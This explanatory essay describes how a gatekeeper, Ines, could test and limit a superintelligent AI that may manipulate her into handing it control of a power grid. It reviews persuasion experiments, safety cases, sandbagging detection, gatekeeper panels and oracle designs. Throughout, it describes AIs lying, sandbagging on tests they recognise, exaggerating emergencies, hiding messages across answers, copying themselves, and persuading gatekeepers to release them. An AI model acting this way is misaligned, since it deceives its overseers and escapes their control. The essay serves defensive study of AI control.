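Ines's colleagues could run the same kind of experiment on her AI. They would choose claims they can check, randomly assign the AI to argue for the true or the false side, and compare how far listeners' beliefs move. A control group would talk to the AI about something else, to show how much beliefs change without the argument. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 14.6 points when an AI argued against it, and by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated subject. The control group in *DeliberationBench* (2026) chatted about travel. Half of that study's 12 topics concerned chatbots, and simply talking to one might change people's views of them.

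This test measures results, so it can catch any manipulation that leads people to false beliefs, even if nobody recognises the technique. But it only works for claims the researchers know to be true or false, and the AI may save its most effective manipulation for a claim they can't check.

Taking part would also be good practice for Ines if someone told her the right answers. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, people had four conversations with an AI, which then argued against an answer they had got right and felt very sure of. When people had learned the right answer after each conversation, they accepted the false answer 21% of the time if the AI had always misled them and 67% if it had always been right. Without that feedback, they accepted it 48% of the time from the misleading AI and 38% from the accurate one, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback taught people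 to distrust an AI that had misled them, but a good record also helped the AI get a false answer accepted.

A gatekeeper could have separate copies of the AI argue for and against the handover, to measure how much its persuasiveness depends on which side it takes. Colleagues who don't know which side the AI favours could judge the two cases, and a fact-checker could compare them. An honest case against the handover would mention the April storm, so the test can expose selective disclosure. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, AIs made false statements in 94% of conversations when defending a wrong answer and in 7% when defending a right one. They abandoned the wrong answer in 8% of conversations and the right one in only one of 1,467.

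If the AI gave up arguing for one side, that would be strong evidence against that side. But GPT-5, the newer of the two models, never gave up in 702 conversations. Both models were also allowed to lie and had no reason to avoid a fact-checker. A superintelligence that expected a fact-checker could mislead with true statements, or deliberately argue badly for the side it opposed.

To find out whether the AI's manner is persuading her, Ines could have an engineer restate its argument in plain language and show that version to someone who hasn't talked to the AI. The restatement would leave out the picture of her father's ward and any flattery. An AI's odds of winning people over were about 2.5 times as high when it flattered them in its first message, but the researchers didn't vary flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

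Much of an AI's influence would survive the restatement, though. In one of the *Just the Facts* experiments, belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10.9 points when the AI tried to persuade people and 11.6 points when it was told only to inform them. It fell by 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. The experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about half the main effect, but the content clearly mattered a great deal. If the content is false or selective, a plain version will be false or selective too. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) expect automatic paraphrasing to do little against deception for this reason, since deception works through the meaning of a message.

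Ines can check the content by having engineers work out the answer from the original records without seeing the AI's argument, which could reveal both false statements and omissions. The more often these engineers would also approve an unsafe handover, the weaker their approval is as evidence of safety. If they approve 80% of safe handovers and, because they miss faults that no engineer has thought of, 40% of unsafe ones, their approval only doubles the odds that the handover is safe. They also can't reproduce a conclusion that only a superintelligence could reach, so their failure to confirm it wouldn't show that it was wrong.

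Waiting tests whether Ines still agrees once the pressure has gone. It works best against false urgency, tiredness and strong emotion, and it might have stopped SoundLogic from letting the AI out, a decision SoundLogic soon regretted. But how long a belief lasts doesn't prove whether it is true or came from manipulation. Dassanayake and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with an AI still reduced belief in conspiracy theories two months later, while the AIs that beat the debaters lost most of their effect on opinion within ten months. Neither result shows whether true beliefs last longer than false ones. Waiting may help most by giving other people time to check the records.

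Ines could also require several gatekeepers to agree without conferring. Each would talk to a separate copy of the AI with no shared memory, and the AI wouldn't know who they were. Someone could then compare the transcripts for contradictions. Another gatekeeper could read only the transcripts, so that the AI couldn't respond to their doubts or tailor its case to them. Concealing the gatekeepers' identities matters because tailored arguments can sway even people who notice the tailoring. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people recognised that an AI was using their personal information to argue for a ranking of stocks, but the AI still influenced their rankings.

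Unanimous agreement among gatekeepers is weaker evidence than one might expect. Suppose GPT-5 could persuade each gatekeeper independently, as often as it persuaded Jones and colleagues' participants. It would persuade all five members of a panel to accept 29% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.9. A ratio of 1,000 would take 33 gatekeepers, who would all accept only about one true claim in 3,600. Counting votes would reject fewer true claims than requiring unanimity. But the gatekeepers, like the jurors in a debate, might share a weakness. A superintelligence might also keep its story consistent by working out what its copies would say.

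### How many trials would be enough?

Dassanayake and colleagues want developers to address manipulation in their safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that using a system won't create unacceptable risk. In one kind of safety case, developers aim to show that the AI couldn't manipulate people even if it tried. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example standard, 99% confidence that the AI succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task in a set of tests.

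If the true success rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 1% at 4,603 trials. So the developer needs about 4,600 trials with no successful manipulations, or about 6,600 with one. The standard applies to each task, so ten tasks would take about 46,000 trials. This would be expensive but not impossible, since Akbulut and colleagues recruited more than 10,000 people for their experiments.

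A success rate of 0.1% is also roughly what the release threshold requires. If an AI could convince Ines of nearly every true claim but only one false claim in 1,000, her being convinced would have a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. GPT-5 convinced people of false answers at about 630 times that 0.1% rate. Even at a rate of 0.1%, an AI that tried to manipulate her in 1,000 separate conversations would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

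The 4,600 trials mean little if the AI can recognise them. It could deliberately fail them (sandbagging) and wait for a real opportunity. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 1% chance that her AI is hostile and would spot every trial. A perfect record can't bring that chance below 1%, because such an AI would also have a perfect record. Her threshold allows a total risk of only about 0.1%, so no number of trials could meet it.

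Dassanayake and colleagues describe ways to look for sandbagging. Researchers can vary the setting and the signs that someone is watching, to see whether the AI suddenly does better. They can also add random noise to the model's parameters. Noise should gradually make a weak model worse, but it may at first improve a model that is holding back, by disrupting its attempt to fail. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that these methods don't yet provide full assurance.

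The volunteers also have to be at least as easy to manipulate as the most vulnerable person who will use the AI. Some tactics, such as blackmail and bribery, may be unethical to test on people. Researchers could instead assume that the AI can manipulate people and test whether safeguards would stop it. They would then need a test attacker at least as skilled as the AI, which Dassanayake and colleagues think will be hard to guarantee once AIs match human experts.

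### Rules that don't depend on noticing manipulation

The simplest rule is never to release the AI, whatever it says. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, an essay on the AI-box games, calls "Just Say No" a winning strategy and any gatekeeper's loss surprising. But gatekeepers who had decided to say no still lost, so Ines shouldn't rely on her own resolve. She could give the power to release the AI to people who never talk to it, or have engineers remove the link in the switching computers. Even if the AI is never released, it could still talk her into a harmful repair.

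A limit on message length would leave the AI less room to persuade the gatekeeper, but it may need to be very tight to make much difference. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limits on length and speed cut the number of factual claims the AIs made by about two thirds and reduced their effect on opinion by 4.2 points. The AIs were still as persuasive as the coached debaters. In *Just the Facts*, halving the length of the AI's replies cut the number of factual claims by only about a third and didn't detectably weaken the replies' effect.

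Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) take this much further in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions, and their low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of answers people have approved in advance. It might say only "yes" or "no", or name one of 32 transformers. It couldn't flatter Ines or mention her father. But if she asked whether it was safe to give the AI control, one false "yes" would be enough to mislead her into doing so.

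The design works better when people can judge the answer afterwards. For choosing a research project, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. Ines could similarly inspect the transformer the oracle names and another chosen at random. The oracle must care only about its reward for the current answer, or it might spread a dangerous message across many answers that each look harmless. Two oracles that each supply half of an answer could also split a dangerous message between them, unless people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

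Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give long answers. It removes the reward for influencing the reader. Suppose Ines asks how many hours of blackouts there will be next month:

1. The oracle writes its prediction, and a random draw decides whether anyone will read it.
2. In one case out of 100, say, nobody reads it. An automatic system waits a month, compares the prediction with what happened, and gives the oracle a higher reward the closer it was.
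3. In the other 99 cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the system switches it off. Only then does Ines read the prediction.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating Ines. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the prediction. One suitable scoring rule subtracts the square of the error from the reward, so the oracle does best by reporting the average outcome it expects. For example, if 10 and 30 hours of blackouts are equally likely, predicting 20 gives an average squared error of 100, while predicting 10 gives 200.

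*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing what affects the reward. The reward doesn't depend on what happens in the world where people read the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to change that world.

This makes the oracle well suited to giving warnings. If it predicts 40 hours of blackouts and Ines prevents them by repairing a line, it is not penalized for the error. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want this kind of self-defeating prediction when they ask about future risks. An oracle rewarded for predictions that come true might instead choose a self-fulfilling one.

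Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea in a small simulation in which a program predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed the profit, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the program publicly predicted 6. The program learned to predict almost perfectly what a company would earn if nobody read the forecast, but it remained wrong about what the company earned when people did read it.

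Ines can't use the counterfactual oracle to decide whether to hand over control. To score its answer, the automatic system would have to observe how a handover went when nobody had read the prediction, so she would have to give up control without knowing what the oracle had said. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the similar example of a medical treatment, which someone has to test whenever the answer stays hidden. She also can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer stays hidden, because the first oracle might predict that she would do so, and its answer would then describe a world in which she had read the second one's answer.

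The oracle also learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in 100 is hidden, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which the hidden answers occur only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. Both versions assume that the AI pursues the reward its designers chose. If it secretly aims to copy itself, it might use its answers to do that and accept a reward of zero.

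### Who should be the gatekeeper?

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that AI safety researchers are the wrong people to guard a dangerous AI, because many of them pride themselves on changing their minds when they hear a good argument. In Tolkien's novel, simple hobbits resist the Ring better than the learned and powerful do. The essay suggests using people selected or trained to resist new arguments, perhaps prison guards or spies, and notes that prisoners rarely talk their way out.

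Readers of the essay objected that a guard who frees a prisoner will almost certainly be punished, and that most prisoners have little to offer. But a superintelligence could offer a cure for cancer. Guards may refuse to free prisoners more because of their incentives than their character. If so, a gatekeeper's incentives may matter as much as their personality.

Some evidence suggests that open-minded people are easier to persuade. *Just the Facts* reports that AI arguments against conspiracy theories worked 3.7 points better for each standard deviation increase in people's scores for open-minded thinking. But those arguments mostly moved people towards the truth. A gatekeeper who never changes their mind will resist true arguments as well as false ones, so the likelihood ratio may be no better.

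Enjoying hard thinking seems more useful than being stubborn. Jones and colleagues found that AIs succeeded somewhat less often in persuading people who enjoy it, while self-rated expertise gave no protection. *Annie, Are You Okay?* did find that people who rated their expertise higher were swayed less, but it advises caution about that result. Neither finding shows that these people were better at telling true arguments from false ones.

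When people were 50% confident in their first answer, AIs were about as persuasive when wrong as when right. At 90% confidence, AIs were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when right, mainly because people who were sure of a correct answer were harder to mislead. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so a gatekeeper needs knowledge as well as confidence.

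In the experiments where AIs argued for and against conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to move. But even among the quarter of participants who were hardest to move, those who heard the case for a theory ended up believing it an estimated 17.5 points more than those who heard the case against.

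Ines could divide the job instead of looking for one person who is both curious and immovable. Curious people could study the AI's arguments and suggest checks, while someone more stubborn holds the power to approve a release. That person would only need to confirm that the AI had passed every test on the list, without judging its arguments.

### Refusing a sound and urgent argument

Strict rules will sometimes make a gatekeeper reject good advice. Suppose the AI correctly says that a fault will cut off the hospital tonight unless the AI gets control. Ines can't finish the tests in time, so she refuses, and patients die.

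The threshold should depend on how much harm refusing would do. If the emergency makes a correct release worth ten times as much, a wrong release does only 100 times as much harm as a right one does good, and Ines needs to be about 99% sure instead of 99.9%. If refusing a sound warning would be as disastrous as releasing a dangerous AI, she needs to be only 50% sure. If she starts at 5%, being convinced by a current AI still wouldn't raise her to 50%.

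This gives a manipulative AI a reason to exaggerate emergencies. Ines could decide in advance that only evidence from outside the AI, such as readings from her own instruments, can lower the threshold. Under that rule, she will also refuse when an emergency is real but only the AI has detected it.

The gatekeeper can reduce the harm from refusing control when a warning is true by treating the warning and the request for control separately. If the AI says the hospital is about to lose power, she can start its generators and send a crew to the line, even if she thinks the warning is probably false. These steps cost little and she can reverse them. The hardest cases are those where only giving the AI control would help. She can make them rarer by installing more backup generators before any emergency and keeping enough trained crews to run the grid without the AI.
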